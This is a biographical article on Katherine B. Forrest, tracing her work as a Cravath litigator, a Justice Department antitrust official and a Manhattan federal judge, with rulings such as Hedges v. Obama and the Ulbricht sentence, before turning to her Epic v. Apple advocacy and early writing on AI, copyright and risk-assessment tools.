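# Katherine B. Forrest: litigator, federal judge and AI lawyer

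## Education, early practice at Cravath and the Justice Department, 1982–2011

Katherine B. Forrest is an American lawyer who was a federal trial judge in Manhattan from 2011 to 2018 and now chairs the artificial intelligence group at Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, a large New York law firm. Readers interested in AI probably know Forrest from *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury and Executioner* (2021), a book on AI in the justice system, or from later arguments about legal rights for AI. Both came late in a career that began with legal work involving record companies and mergers.

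### From history to law

Forrest grew up in Connecticut in a family that lived on food stamps for four years and was homeless for six months. She attended Choate Rosemary Hall, a private school in Wallingford, on a scholarship and graduated in 1982. She then majored in women's studies at Wesleyan University, graduating in 1986.

Forrest then planned to become a professor of women's history, through a New York University programme that led to both a law degree and a doctorate in history. Law school was "a hedge against the financial vicissitudes" of that life, she told her old student newspaper in The Wesleyan Argus' *Katherine Forrest ’86 on Her Time as a Federal Judge*. She changed her plan after a summer job at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, following her second year of law school, because commercial litigation (lawsuits between businesses) interested her far more than she had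 expected. She took the law degree in 1990, without the doctorate, and joined Cravath the same year.

Large firms like Cravath have two main ranks, associates and partners. Associates are salaried lawyers who do much of the research and drafting, and after some years the firm either promotes them or expects them to leave. Partners own the firm, contribute capital, share the profit and choose new partners. At many firms a partner's share depends on the clients they bring in, so one partner may earn ten times as much as another. Cravath used a "lockstep" system, which raised partners' pay with seniority, and the legal news site Above the Law reported that its best-paid partners earned at most three times as much as its worst-paid.

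Forrest became a partner at Cravath in 1998. Over the next twelve years the firm's average profit per partner routinely topped $2 million, and her partnership income for 2009 was $2.4 million. Federal judges and senior Justice Department officials earned salaries in the low six figures. A partner who moves to such a job has to give up the partnership, but Forrest took back her capital and, as Above the Law noted in a correction, was still owed significant deferred pay.

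### How a federal case moves

The copyright cases described below all began in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court that covers Manhattan. A single judge runs each case, ruling on the lawyers' motions, deciding what evidence a jury may hear and, in criminal cases, setting the sentence. The jury settles disputed facts, though in some civil cases the judge does that too, in a bench trial. Many civil cases end before trial. If the facts that matter are not in dispute, either side can ask for summary judgment, and the judge then decides the claim from the written filings.

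The losing side can appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews rulings of the Southern District. A panel, usually of three judges, hears no witnesses but reviews the case record and written arguments for errors by the trial judge. It can uphold the ruling, reverse it, or send all or part of the case back for more work. The Supreme Court sits above the appeals courts and chooses most of the cases it hears.

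A trial judge in this system must follow the Second Circuit and the Supreme Court but is not bound by other trial judges' opinions. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa asked Forrest about this in a written question in 2011. Forrest replied in *Responses of Katherine B. Forrest* that a district judge applies higher courts' precedent "irrespective of any personal views".

### UMG Recordings v. MP3.com

In January 2000 the San Diego company MP3.com launched My.MP3.com, which promised to let subscribers listen to their own CDs from any computer with an internet connection. MP3.com had bought tens of thousands of popular CDs and copied them onto its own servers, so subscribers did not upload their music. After putting a CD into the computer's drive for a few seconds to prove ownership, or buying it from one of the company's partner shops, a subscriber could play MP3.com's copy.

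The major record companies sued within weeks. Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy a work, and MP3.com had plainly made copies, so its main hope was fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a licence. American judges decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

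The case went to Judge Jed Rakoff, whose seat on the court Forrest would later fill. Rakoff (2000), in *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.*, found against the company on all four factors. The purpose was commercial because MP3.com, though it did not yet charge users, hoped to sell advertising to a large audience. MP3.com called the service a transformative "space shift" that spared people from carrying discs around. Rakoff replied that a transformative use adds new meaning or expression, and MP3.com had only sent the same recordings through another medium. The company also cited cases in which courts had excused the copying of software, but Rakoff pointed out that those defendants had copied to build a new product. The second and third factors took little argument, because recorded music is creative work close to the core of what copyright protects and MP3.com had copied every disc whole.

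The fourth factor was more contested. MP3.com argued that the service could only help CD sales, because nobody could use it without owning the CD. It also argued that the record companies had not shown that a real market existed for such licences. Rakoff held that benefiting an old market does not give anyone the right to take over a new one, and that copyright owners may keep a new market closed. That proposition is broad, because an owner could in principle charge for almost any unlicensed use, and the Second Circuit had earlier referred to licensing markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Rakoff did not need so broad a rule, though, because the record companies had evidence that they were already signing licences.

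Some of that evidence came in through Forrest. Rakoff's first citation on the licensing point is to testimony attached to a "Forrest" affidavit, a sworn statement that lawyers commonly use to put documents before a court. His opinion lists Forrest and Evan Chesler, also of Cravath, as counsel for two of the ten plaintiffs, Warner Bros. Records and Atlantic. Lawyers from Arnold & Porter and elsewhere also represented those two companies. Universal, whose initials give the case its name, had no Cravath lawyer.

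Rakoff ruled on liability on 28 April 2000. Six weeks later Warner and BMG settled. Paul (2000), in *MP3.com settles music suit*, cited unnamed sources who put the payment at $15 million to $25 million for each label, plus small fees each time a user registered a CD or played a song. Sony and EMI also settled. Only Universal continued the case, and in September Rakoff found that MP3.com had infringed wilfully and set damages at $25,000 per CD. The law allowed up to $150,000, according to CNNfn's *told to pay label* (2000).

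The total depended on how many of Universal's CDs MP3.com had copied. MP3.com said no more than 4,700 and Universal said nearer 10,000, so the range was $118 million to $250 million, according to Out-Law News' *MP3.com ordered to pay $118 million in copyright case*. Rakoff wanted a figure high enough to deter other internet companies. The two sides ended the case in November with a $53.4 million judgment, which MP3.com agreed not to appeal, and a licence for Universal's music, both announced in Tech Insider's *Universal Music Group Grants MP3.com License for My.MP3.com Service* (2000). Forrest seems to have had no part in this last stage. Warner had left the case by then, and Rakoff's August 2000 opinion, from the damages phase, lists only two lawyers for the plaintiffs, neither of them from Cravath.

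### Martha Graham's dances and LimeWire

Forrest had a larger role in a dispute over the rights to the dances of Martha Graham, the American choreographer who died in 1991. Graham's heir, Ronald Protas, and the dance centre she had founded both claimed the rights. Cravath took the centre's case without charge in December 2001. According to LawFuel (2004), Forrest and a senior attorney, Joanne Gentile, led the team at trial and on appeal.

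In *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, the trial judge, Cedarbaum, described the central dispute as the ownership of copyrights in 70 dances. She heard the case without a jury and ruled in August 2002. Two years later the Second Circuit upheld most of her decision, which left the great majority of the dances with the centre, but it sent the question of seven dances back to her. The parties then returned to the appeals court, and Oberdorfer, writing for a later panel, called that round the "third chapter" of the dispute in that court.

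The other large internet case of these years was LimeWire, which was legally harder than MP3.com. LimeWire was a peer-to-peer program that let users copy music from one another's computers. The company itself copied nothing, so the thirteen record companies that sued in August 2006 had to show that it was liable for what its users did. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had held in *MGM v. Grokster* that anyone who distributes a device with the object of promoting infringement is liable for the resulting infringement.

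Forrest is listed first on the brief that asked for summary judgment. Forrest, Sankoorikal and Gentile (2008) began *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion* with the users, because the company could not be liable unless somebody had infringed. They picked thirty sample recordings and showed that several users were sharing identical copies of each. They could tell the copies were identical from the "hash", a code computed from a file's contents that changes if any of the contents change.

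The rest of the argument was about intent. By the plaintiffs' count, about 93% of the material available and nearly 99% of download requests were infringing. The lawyers tried to show that the company intended this. It had pursued former users of Napster, the file-sharing service that the courts had already stopped, its income depended on a large audience for free music, and it had declined to install readily available filters. This was advocacy, but its structure follows *Grokster* closely. The lawyers argued from what the software's makers intended and how they designed it, and treated the program's behaviour as evidence of both.

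In *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Group LLC*, Wood (2010) granted the record companies summary judgment in May 2010 on inducement, the *Grokster* theory, and on state-law claims covering older recordings. The 2008 brief had also argued that LimeWire knowingly contributed to the infringement, but Cravath's *Summary Judgment Victory for Major Record Companies* (2010) does not include that claim in its list of wins. Its list of the lawyers involved names Max Shulman and Stephen Madsen as the partners and omits Forrest. The counsel named in Wood's opinion are all from other firms. Forrest can fairly be credited with the 2008 brief, whose leading argument succeeded, but hardly with the whole case.

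### Antitrust work and the Justice Department

LimeWire had filed eight antitrust counterclaims, and the court dismissed all of them in December 2007. Antitrust is the law against monopolies, price-fixing and mergers that harm competition. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and makes it unlawful to monopolise a market, and the Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and wait before completing it. One of the agencies may allow the deal, demand more documents (a "second request"), negotiate changes or sue to block it.

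Much of Forrest's practice involved getting clients through that process. Cravath's *Katherine B. Forrest*, a biography from her years as a partner there, lists the merger of AOL and Time Warner, the sale of Warner Music Group and Bacardi's purchase of Grey Goose vodka. It also mentions a published chapter on second requests, two then-recent copyright trials as lead counsel, and seven appeals. In 2010 she represented United Airlines in winning approval for its merger with Continental.

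In October of that year Forrest left Cravath for the Justice Department. Christine Varney, who headed its Antitrust Division, recruited her as a Deputy Assistant Attorney General, one step below Varney. According to JD Journal's *Cravath Swain’s Forrest Leaves Firm for Department of Justice*, the job was to oversee the Division's criminal and civil programmes. The criminal side prosecutes secret agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and bid-rigging, for which companies pay fines and executives can go to prison. The civil side reviews mergers and sues over monopolies and other anticompetitive conduct. In civil cases the government asks a judge for an order to stop or undo the merger or conduct. Career lawyers investigate both kinds of case, and a deputy supervises them and advises the head of the Division on whether to bring a case.

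During Forrest's year there, the Division settled with Comcast in January 2011 over its takeover of NBC Universal and sued in August to block AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile USA. Neither JD Journal nor Cravath (2018), in announcing her return to the firm, links her to a particular matter. In Leaders' *Transformative Work in the Technology Sector*, she also described the post in general terms, saying it had taught her how officials review mergers and investigate competition problems, and what part policy and politics play.

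Forrest had wanted to be a judge before she went to Washington. She told The Wesleyan Argus that she had already interviewed with Senator Chuck Schumer of New York as a shortlisted candidate, and that she went to the Justice Department because President Obama could get no judges through Congress in his first nine months. Those nine months ended about a year before she took the job, so the dates do not quite fit, but the order of events is clear enough. While she was at the Department, Schumer called to ask whether she still wanted to be a judge. She said yes, and he told her he would announce her the next day. Obama nominated her to the Southern District in May 2011.

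## Rulings as a federal trial judge, 2011–2018

### Confirmation and caseload

Obama nominated Forrest on Schumer's recommendation, and she appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee five weeks later, on 8 June 2011. Schumer introduced her there as a lawyer whose practice suited the people who bring cases in the Southern District, according to the committee's *Confirmation Hearings on Federal Appointments* (2012). The Senate confirmed her by voice vote on 13 October, and she took office four days later.

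During Forrest's confirmation, Senator Grassley asked in writing how she would decide a question that no higher court had settled. She answered that she would start with the words of the statute, look at its legislative history if they were unclear, and decide "on the narrowest possible grounds". She also promised to set trial dates early and keep to them. In almost seven years as a judge, she handled several thousand cases and, according to The Wesleyan Argus, presided over 104 trials. One was the 2014 terrorism trial of the London preacher Abu Hamza, whom she sentenced to life in prison.

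### Hedges v. Obama

On 31 December 2011 Obama signed the annual defence bill. Section 1021(b)(2) appeared to let the military hold without trial anyone who was part of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or "associated forces", or who had "substantially supported" them. Chris Hedges, a Pulitzer Prize-winning foreign correspondent who had written about al-Qaeda, sued with several other writers and activists. They feared that the government might treat their work as support, and argued that the provision violated the First Amendment, which protects speech and association, and the Fifth, which guarantees due process.

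Government lawyers replied that the section only restated a law that Congress had passed a week after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They argued that the plaintiffs had no reason to fear the new law because nobody had detained them under the old one in ten years. At a hearing in March 2012, Forrest repeatedly asked whether the plaintiffs' past work could lead to their detention. The lawyers would not answer, could not define the disputed terms, and called no witnesses. After Forrest temporarily blocked the section in May, the government changed its position and said that independent journalism of the kind the plaintiffs had described would not, "without more", expose them to detention.

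In *Hedges v. Obama et al*, Forrest (2012) made the ban permanent on 12 September. She wrote that a plaintiff's right to sue depends on the facts when the case begins, so the government could not remove it with a late and qualified assurance. She thought the new section reached more people than the 2001 law, which covered those who had carried out or aided the attacks and those who harboured them. She found the section too broad because it could cover protected speech, and too vague because people could not tell what conduct might get them detained. When the government asked her to defer to the President and Congress in wartime, she answered that courts now regard their deference over the internment of Japanese Americans as an embarrassment. She called it "dangerous" to suggest that detainees could simply challenge their detention afterwards, since such challenges take years and go to a single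 judge instead of a jury.

Her order barred enforcement "in any manner, as to any person". The American Prospect called the opinion courageous but expected it to face difficulty in the higher courts. A writer at Lawfare, a site on national security law, could not tell whether the May order blocked all of section 1021 or only part of it. A law professor writing at The Volokh Conspiracy recalled finding her reasoning "quite puzzling" in *Second Circuit Vacates District Court Injunction on Indefinite Detention* (2013). Government lawyers called the ruling "unprecedented", according to Hedges's account in Truthdig's *We Won — for Now*.

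The permanent injunction lasted five days before Raymond Lohier, a Second Circuit judge, suspended it on 17 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hedges v. Obama*. The appeals court kept it suspended until it ruled. In July 2013, the Second Circuit threw the injunction out in *Hedges v. Obama* (2013). Lewis Kaplan, a fellow Southern District judge sitting temporarily on the appeals court, wrote for a unanimous panel. He relied on a subsection stating that section 1021 does not change existing law on the detention of American citizens, so the American plaintiffs had nothing to challenge. The foreign plaintiffs, including the Icelandic politician Birgitta Jónsdóttir, could in principle fall under the section but had not shown a sufficient threat that the government would detain them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014.

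The panel did not reach the constitutional questions, so no higher court has rejected Forrest's view that the words were too vague. But her decision to strike down a provision nationwide is hard to reconcile with what she told Grassley, given that Kaplan resolved the case by closely reading one page of statute.

### Peterson v. Islamic Republic of Iran

In 1983 a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen at a barracks in Beirut. Victims of this and other attacks sponsored by Iran later won billions of dollars in judgments from a federal court in Washington, but Iran did not pay. Their lawyers found about $1.75 billion in bonds in a Citibank account in New York. The account was in the name of Clearstream, a Luxembourg company that holds securities for other institutions, but the victims said the real owner was Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank.

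American law generally protects a foreign central bank's property from seizure. In August 2012, while the case was before the Southern District, Congress removed that protection for the assets in this one lawsuit, which the law identified by its docket number. The judge still had to find that Iran owned the assets and that nobody else had a constitutionally protected interest in them. Bank Markazi argued that Congress had in effect decided the case, which under the Constitution only a court may do.

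Forrest ruled for the victims early in 2013 and ordered the release of the money that July. In a passage reproduced by the SDNY Blog, she complained that the defendants had "filled the proverbial kitchen sink with arguments" and declined to answer each one. She focused on where the money went. Clearstream had at first paid the interest on the bonds straight to Bank Markazi, and in 2008 the bank told Clearstream to route it through an Italian bank, Banca UBAE. Forrest reasoned that adding an intermediary had not changed who benefited. She also held that Congress had changed the law for a pending case, which it is free to do, and had left her a real question to decide. The required findings were "not mere fig leaves", because Clearstream or UBAE might have turned out to own part of the assets.

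The Second Circuit agreed with Forrest in 2014, and the Supreme Court did so in April 2016 by six votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion quotes the fig-leaves passage. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, compared the law to a statute that changes the rules for a single fence dispute so that one neighbour wins. He pointed out that Bank Markazi had insisted it was the sole owner of the assets, so both of the facts left for Forrest to find were already well established when Congress acted. Roberts seems right about that, but Ginsburg answered that Congress may change the legal standard even when nobody contests the facts. Iran also took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which found in *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), by ten votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction over the claims about Bank Markazi.

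In a related suit, many of the same families sought another $1.68 billion, the proceeds of bonds that Clearstream had held for Iran. Forrest dismissed the case in February 2015. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017), she reasoned that there was no cash in New York to hand over, only a right to payment in Luxembourg. In November 2017 the Second Circuit, in *Peterson v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, accepted that the assets were abroad but held that a New York court might still order Clearstream to bring them in. After Forrest left the bench, Judge Loretta Preska ordered the transfer, but the appeals court sent that order back in 2024 (*Peterson v. Bank Markazi*). *Bank Must Turn Over $1.68B To Iran Terror Attack Victims* (Berg, 2026) reported that a New York federal judge again ordered Clearstream to hand over the money on 31 March 2026.

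### United States v. Ulbricht

Silk Road was a website where people bought illegal drugs from January 2011 to October 2013. Customers reached it through Tor, software that hides a user's location, and paid in bitcoin. Ross Ulbricht created and ran the site and earned a commission on sales.

Ulbricht's lawyers tried to end the case before trial by arguing that he had only built a website on which other people committed crimes. They also argued that bitcoin was not money under the money-laundering law. Forrest rejected both arguments in July 2014. She likened Ulbricht to a builder who designs a house with hidden exits and places to stash drugs, and reasoned that bitcoin exists to hold value and pay for things. In February 2015, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted him on all seven counts. Around the time of the trial, someone posted Forrest's home address, telephone number and Social Security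 number online.

The law required at least twenty years in prison and allowed life. The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow, recommended life. Prosecutors asked for a sentence well above the minimum and, The Daily Dot reported, wanted Forrest to "send a clear message" to anyone tempted to copy Ulbricht. The defence argued that Silk Road had made drug use less dangerous by moving sales off the street.

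On 29 May 2015, Forrest sentenced Ulbricht to two life terms plus 40 years, without parole. She spoke for nearly an hour before giving the sentence and said she had spent more than 100 hours on the decision. She told Ulbricht that he was a "complicated person" who did not fit the usual criminal profile, according to BuzzFeed News' *Silk Road Mastermind Appeals His Life Sentence*. But she rejected the claim that the site reduced harm. According to Vice's *Unsealed Transcript Shows How a Judge Justified Ross Ulbricht’s Life Sentence*, she called Silk Road a "market expander" that brought drugs to new buyers and to people trying to quit. She said no dealer from the Bronx had ever made the harm-reduction argument to her, and called it an argument of the "privileged". Fortune (2015) reported that she also relied on the scale of the business, on Ulbricht's attempts to hire killers, and on two parents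 who told the court about their children's fatal overdoses.

Critics objected mainly to the length of the sentence. In *Why a judge threw the book at Silk Road’s founder*, the journalist Jeff John Roberts (2015) asked why a man "whose only weapon was a keyboard" had received a longer sentence than many murderers. Ulbricht had no earlier convictions. Prosecutors presented evidence that he had paid for several murders, but nobody appears to have died as a result, and no jury convicted him of ordering one. Supporters also pointed to two federal agents on a parallel investigation in Baltimore who had allegedly stolen bitcoin from the site. According to *Silk Road Creator Ross Ulbricht Sentenced to Life in Prison*, Forrest had ruled that those agents played no part in the New York investigation that shut down Silk Road.

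The case for the sentence rests partly on those murder plots. American judges may consider uncharged conduct at sentencing if the evidence shows that it more likely than not occurred, a much lower standard than a jury must apply. Prosecutors also linked Silk Road to at least six deaths, and Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, repeated that figure in the DEA's *Ross Ulbricht, A/k/a “Dread Pirate Roberts,” Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015). Forrest also had a point about equal treatment, since courts routinely give long sentences to poorer people who sell far smaller quantities. Deterrence is her weakest reason, because other hidden drug markets grew after the sentence. The FBI estimated that one of them, AlphaBay, was ten times the size of Silk Road when the authorities closed it in 2017.

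At argument in October 2016, the appeals judges also questioned the justice of such a long sentence, Courthouse News reported, but the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (2017) unanimously upheld the conviction and sentence. Judge Gerard Lynch wrote that the panel did not reach this result "lightly". Appeals courts decide only whether the trial judge's sentence was within the permitted range, not whether they would have chosen it themselves, and the law firm Patterson Belknap stressed this deference in its summary. In the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Doherty's *Ross Ulbricht Loses His Appeal Over Conviction and Sentencing* (2017) accused Lynch of holding the defence's criticism of the drug war against Ulbricht. Two drug-policy reform groups, the Drug Policy Alliance and Law Enforcement Action Partnership (2018), backed a petition to the Supreme Court, which turned it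 down. Courts still rely on the Second Circuit's ruling; Syfert's citation record, *United States v. Ulbricht*, lists a 2025 decision by the same court that uses it for the rule on uncharged conduct.

Donald Trump promised at the Libertarian Party's 2024 convention to free Ulbricht, and gave him a full pardon on 21 January 2025, the day after returning to office. A pardon cancels the punishment without finding a legal error, so the appeals ruling stands.

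### Goldman v. Breitbart

In July 2016 Justin Goldman photographed the American football player Tom Brady on a street with an executive of the Boston Celtics basketball team, and posted the picture to Snapchat. Other people copied it to Twitter. News sites, including Breitbart, Yahoo and *The Boston Globe*, then embedded those tweets in articles about whether Brady was helping the Celtics recruit a star player. Goldman had not licensed any of these uses, and he sued.

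To embed a tweet, a publisher pastes a short piece of code into its page. The code makes each reader's browser fetch the photo from Twitter's server and show it as part of the article, so the publisher never stores a copy. Copyright owners have an exclusive right to display their work publicly. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held in a case about Google's image search that a website displays an image only if the image is on its own server. Publishers relied on this "server test" for a decade.

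In February 2018, Forrest rejected the argument that displaying a photo requires possessing a copy of it. She found no such requirement in the Copyright Act, which defines displaying as showing a copy by "any other device or process". The publishers had taken active steps to put the photo in front of their readers, and she thought the file's location was a technicality those readers could not see. She drew on *Aereo*, a 2014 decision in which the Supreme Court held a television streaming company liable even though it gave each subscriber a separate tiny antenna. She also distinguished the Google case because users there had clicked on an image to see it, while Goldman's photo appeared as soon as the article opened.

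Her ruling covered only the display question. The publishers could still argue fair use, or that Goldman had given up control of the picture by posting it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the decision threatened ordinary linking on the web. The Second Circuit declined to take an early appeal, and the case ended without an appeals court ruling on the display question.

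Courts have since divided over the server test. In 2021 Rakoff, who had decided the MP3.com case, rejected it in a dispute over an embedded video of a starving polar bear, and another Southern District judge did the same in 2022. The Ninth Circuit reaffirmed the test in 2023, in a case photographers brought against Instagram. A publisher that embeds a photo therefore has a strong defence in California but a doubtful one in New York.

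### Ragbir v. Sessions

Ravi Ragbir, an immigrant from Trinidad, became a lawful permanent resident in 1994 and lost his right to stay after a conviction for wire fraud in 2001. For about nine years the authorities let him remain while he reported to them regularly. He married an American and became a prominent campaigner for immigrants' rights in New York. When he reported as usual in January 2018, officers arrested him and prepared to deport him.

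Ragbir asked the court to order his release. Forrest accepted that the government had the power to remove him and that immigration law allowed it to detain him, but held that the sudden arrest violated due process. She reasoned that the government owed him time to put his affairs in order because it had let him build a life under its supervision for years. "Petitioner is entitled to the freedom to say goodbye," she wrote, and compared the government's treatment of him with that of "regimes we revile as unjust". She read the opinion aloud in court on 29 January and told The Wesleyan Argus that it was the only one she ever read from the bench.

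The order released Ragbir but did not forbid his deportation. Its legal reasoning was adventurous, because Forrest accepted most of the government's reading of the statute and then derived a right to an orderly departure from general principles. The Second Circuit vacated the ruling in July 2019, so it has no force as precedent.

By then another lawsuit was protecting Ragbir. In it, he claimed that officials had singled him out because he criticised them. The Second Circuit allowed the claim to proceed in April 2019, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside the following year. In 2022 the government settled, agreeing not to deport him for three years. President Biden pardoned Ragbir for his fraud conviction on 19 January 2025, two days before Trump pardoned Ulbricht.

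### Technology and the individual

In *Goldman* and *Ulbricht*, Forrest carefully explained how a technology worked, then asked what its users were doing with it. In both cases she concluded that an unusual design should not exempt familiar conduct from the law. Rakoff had reasoned similarly in the MP3.com case, when Forrest represented record companies. Her copyright rulings did not always favour owners. In August 2017 she ruled for Ethan and Hila Klein, who had used parts of another YouTuber's video in a mocking commentary. After examining how the Kleins had interrupted and criticised the clips, she found their video to be fair use, but warned that reaction videos with less commentary might not qualify.

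*Hedges* and *Ragbir* show her concern for the people before her. In *Hedges* she wrote that each witness was "sincere and direct" and based the plaintiffs' right to sue on that testimony. In *Ragbir* her argument rested mostly on the details of one man's life. She also went further beyond settled law in these two rulings than in any others, and the Second Circuit vacated both.

Ulbricht's sentence fits this pattern less easily because, although Forrest plainly studied him as an individual, a sentence meant partly to deter strangers punishes a person for what others might do. In the second Iranian suit, her attention to how banks hold securities worked against bereaved families. Her largest antitrust case had little to do with either technology or individuals. It concerned claims that Goldman Sachs and others had driven up the price of aluminium by controlling warehouses. In 2014 she dismissed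 one group of buyers' claims because they had not shown that the defendants intended to manipulate prices. In 2016 she dismissed the claims of companies that had bought aluminium directly from producers, ruling that they were not the proper plaintiffs. The Second Circuit revived those companies' claims in 2019.

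## Return to Cravath, Epic v. Apple and the first writing on AI, 2018–2022

Forrest left the bench in September 2018. She told The Wesleyan Argus that she left because she had divorced and needed to put two children through college. She returned to Cravath as a partner and started an AI practice there, but her best-known case from these years was Epic v. Apple, an antitrust trial involving a video game company.

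### Epic Games v. Apple

The most popular version of Epic Games' *Fortnite* is free to play, and Epic earns its money from the costumes, dance moves and other extras that players buy inside the game. On iPhones and iPads, Apple required those purchases to go through its own payment system and kept 30% of each. Epic wanted Apple to lower the commission and open up its devices. When Apple refused, Epic broke its contract with Apple in August 2020 by adding its own payment option to the game, and sued. Apple countersued for the breach.

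Much of the case depended on how the court defined the market. Epic argued that the market was Apple's own devices, which would make Apple a monopolist by definition. Apple said the market was all digital video games, where it had many competitors.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried the case without a jury over sixteen days in May 2021 in Oakland, California. The court's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2021) lists Forrest first among Epic's lawyers, and she gave the opening statement. Using mostly Apple's internal documents, she argued that the company had built a "walled garden" to stop customers from leaving, and said its most common flower was the Venus fly trap. She also cited an expert's estimate that Apple had made profit margins of 75% to 78% in 2018 and 2019, according to the Daily Herald's *Apple's 'walled garden' faces Epic attack in app store trial*.

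In her *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), Gonzalez Rogers rejected both sides' market definitions and defined the market as mobile game transactions. She found that Apple had more than 55% of that market and very high profits, but wrote that "success is not illegal". She also found that Epic had not shown that rivals faced barriers to entry, or that Apple's conduct had reduced output or innovation. Epic had therefore not proved that Apple was a monopolist, though she wrote that someone might be able to.

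In *Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers (2021) decided nine of Epic's ten counts for Apple, six under the Sherman Act and three under California's antitrust statute. In those counts, Epic had accused Apple of maintaining monopolies, restraining trade and tying, which here meant forcing developers in the App Store to use Apple's payment system. Epic won the tenth count, under California's Unfair Competition Law, because Apple's "anti-steering" rules stopped developers from telling customers about other ways to pay. The judge ordered Apple to drop those rules nationwide. Apple won its counterclaim, so Epic owed Apple 30% of the $12.2 million that Epic had collected through its own payment option by the end of October 2020, plus 30% of anything it had collected since. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment except for its ruling on attorney fees. Judge Milan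 Smith wrote the opinion, and Judge Sidney Thomas dissented in part.

Forrest therefore lost the monopoly argument she had opened with, but the two companies are still fighting over the one count Epic won. In January 2024 Apple began allowing links to outside payment pages, but it charged a standard commission of 27%, or 12% for members of its Small Business Program, on anything a customer bought within seven days of following a link. Developers also had to pay their own card fees, so the links saved them little or nothing. Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and barred any commission on those purchases. That December the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on fees went too far.

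The Supreme Court refused to pause the contempt order in May 2026, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court declines to pause order holding Apple in contempt* (2026). On 30 June it agreed to hear Apple's appeal, but only on whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order whose text never mentioned the conduct. Argument is on 11 January 2027. Meanwhile, Apple collects nothing on linked purchases in the United States. Apple has asked Gonzalez Rogers to approve rates of 5% to 15%, Epic says the rate should be zero, and she had set no rate by mid-November, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

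### From copyright to AI

As a young lawyer, Forrest had music clients, like those in the MP3.com case, who were "caught up in the digital transformation". In private, she read about quantum physics and theories of consciousness. She told Benjamin (2024), in *A Conversation With Technology Expert and former Judge Katherine B. Forrest*, that the work and the reading together quickly led her to AI.

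In the same interview, Forrest said she first spoke publicly about AI in 2017, in a talk to the Copyright Society on AI and theories of agency. But the Copyright Society's *Donald C. Brace Memorial Lecture 2018* (2018) dates her lecture, "Copyright Law and Artificial Intelligence: Emerging Issues", to 5 November 2018. These are almost certainly the same talk, and the date she gave in the interview is a year too early. The host is the same, and a passage from the 2018 lecture, quoted in CCC's *AI & Copyright*, names agency as one of the lecture's two subjects. If so, Forrest began speaking publicly about AI two months after she left the bench.

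The lecture's other subject was the ownership of works created by AI, which Forrest argued could lead to complex disputes. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, so a picture or song that a machine makes alone may belong to nobody. CCC, a company that licenses copyrighted text, expected the problem to be manageable because people would still direct AI projects and would count as the authors.

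Agency law makes a person or company answerable for what someone else does on their behalf. Forrest thought AI would raise questions here too, particularly "distributed" AI, which runs across many machines. If several companies supply and operate parts of a system, it can be hard to say on whose behalf it acts. Her LimeWire brief had dealt with an easier version of this problem, because the program's users did the copying and a single company had designed it. Neither question in the lecture depends on whether a machine could be conscious.

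At Cravath, Forrest also began writing a column on technology in the *New York Law Journal*. In 2020 she received a Burton Award, a prize for legal writing, for an article called "The Holographic Judge", according to the New York Academy of Sciences. She wrote chapters on AI for two reference works on commercial litigation and discussed algorithmic bias on the television science programme *NOVA*. By then her main subject was criminal justice.

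### Risk assessment tools

A risk assessment tool is software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Designers choose facts from past defendants' records, such as age and number of arrests, and work out how much weight each should carry in the prediction. The tool then applies those weights to a new defendant's record to produce a score. Courts use the scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Most of the tools are simple enough to calculate "on the back of a napkin", as Alex Chohlas-Wood of Stanford put it in UVA Law's *Artificial-Intelligence-panel*, a 2021 discussion that Rakoff moderated.

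In *Could Machines Do Criminal Justice Better?*, an article from her second period at Cravath, Forrest suggested that machines, which have no race, age or income, might treat similar defendants alike, something bias training for people had failed to achieve. But she warned that the company selling a tool chooses its inputs and sets their weights, and that no national standard requires the person choosing the inputs to know anything about criminology. The data come from the past, so if police arrested too many people in black neighbourhoods, the tool may continue that pattern. An old arrest for marijuana possession may also still raise a score in a state that has since legalised the drug.

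Some of this is outdated or imprecise. The article lists race among the possible inputs and asks who decides whether it should count for 1% or 99%. But most current tools leave race out, as law professor Jessica Eaglin explained on the Virginia panel. She said racial patterns enter through other facts, such as age at first arrest, which depends partly on where police make arrests.

Forrest's main legal example was *State v. Loomis*. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to the lesser offences of operating a vehicle without the owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. The judge received a report with a score from COMPAS, the most common of these tools. The judge told Loomis that the score marked him as a high risk to the community, and sentenced him to six years. Loomis asked how the software had produced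 the score, but its maker, Northpointe, treated that as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could still challenge the score itself and that judges could consider a score as long as it did not determine the severity of a sentence.

The article ended without answering the question in its title. Forrest wrote that AI could be as good or as limited as its designers made it.

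### *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner*

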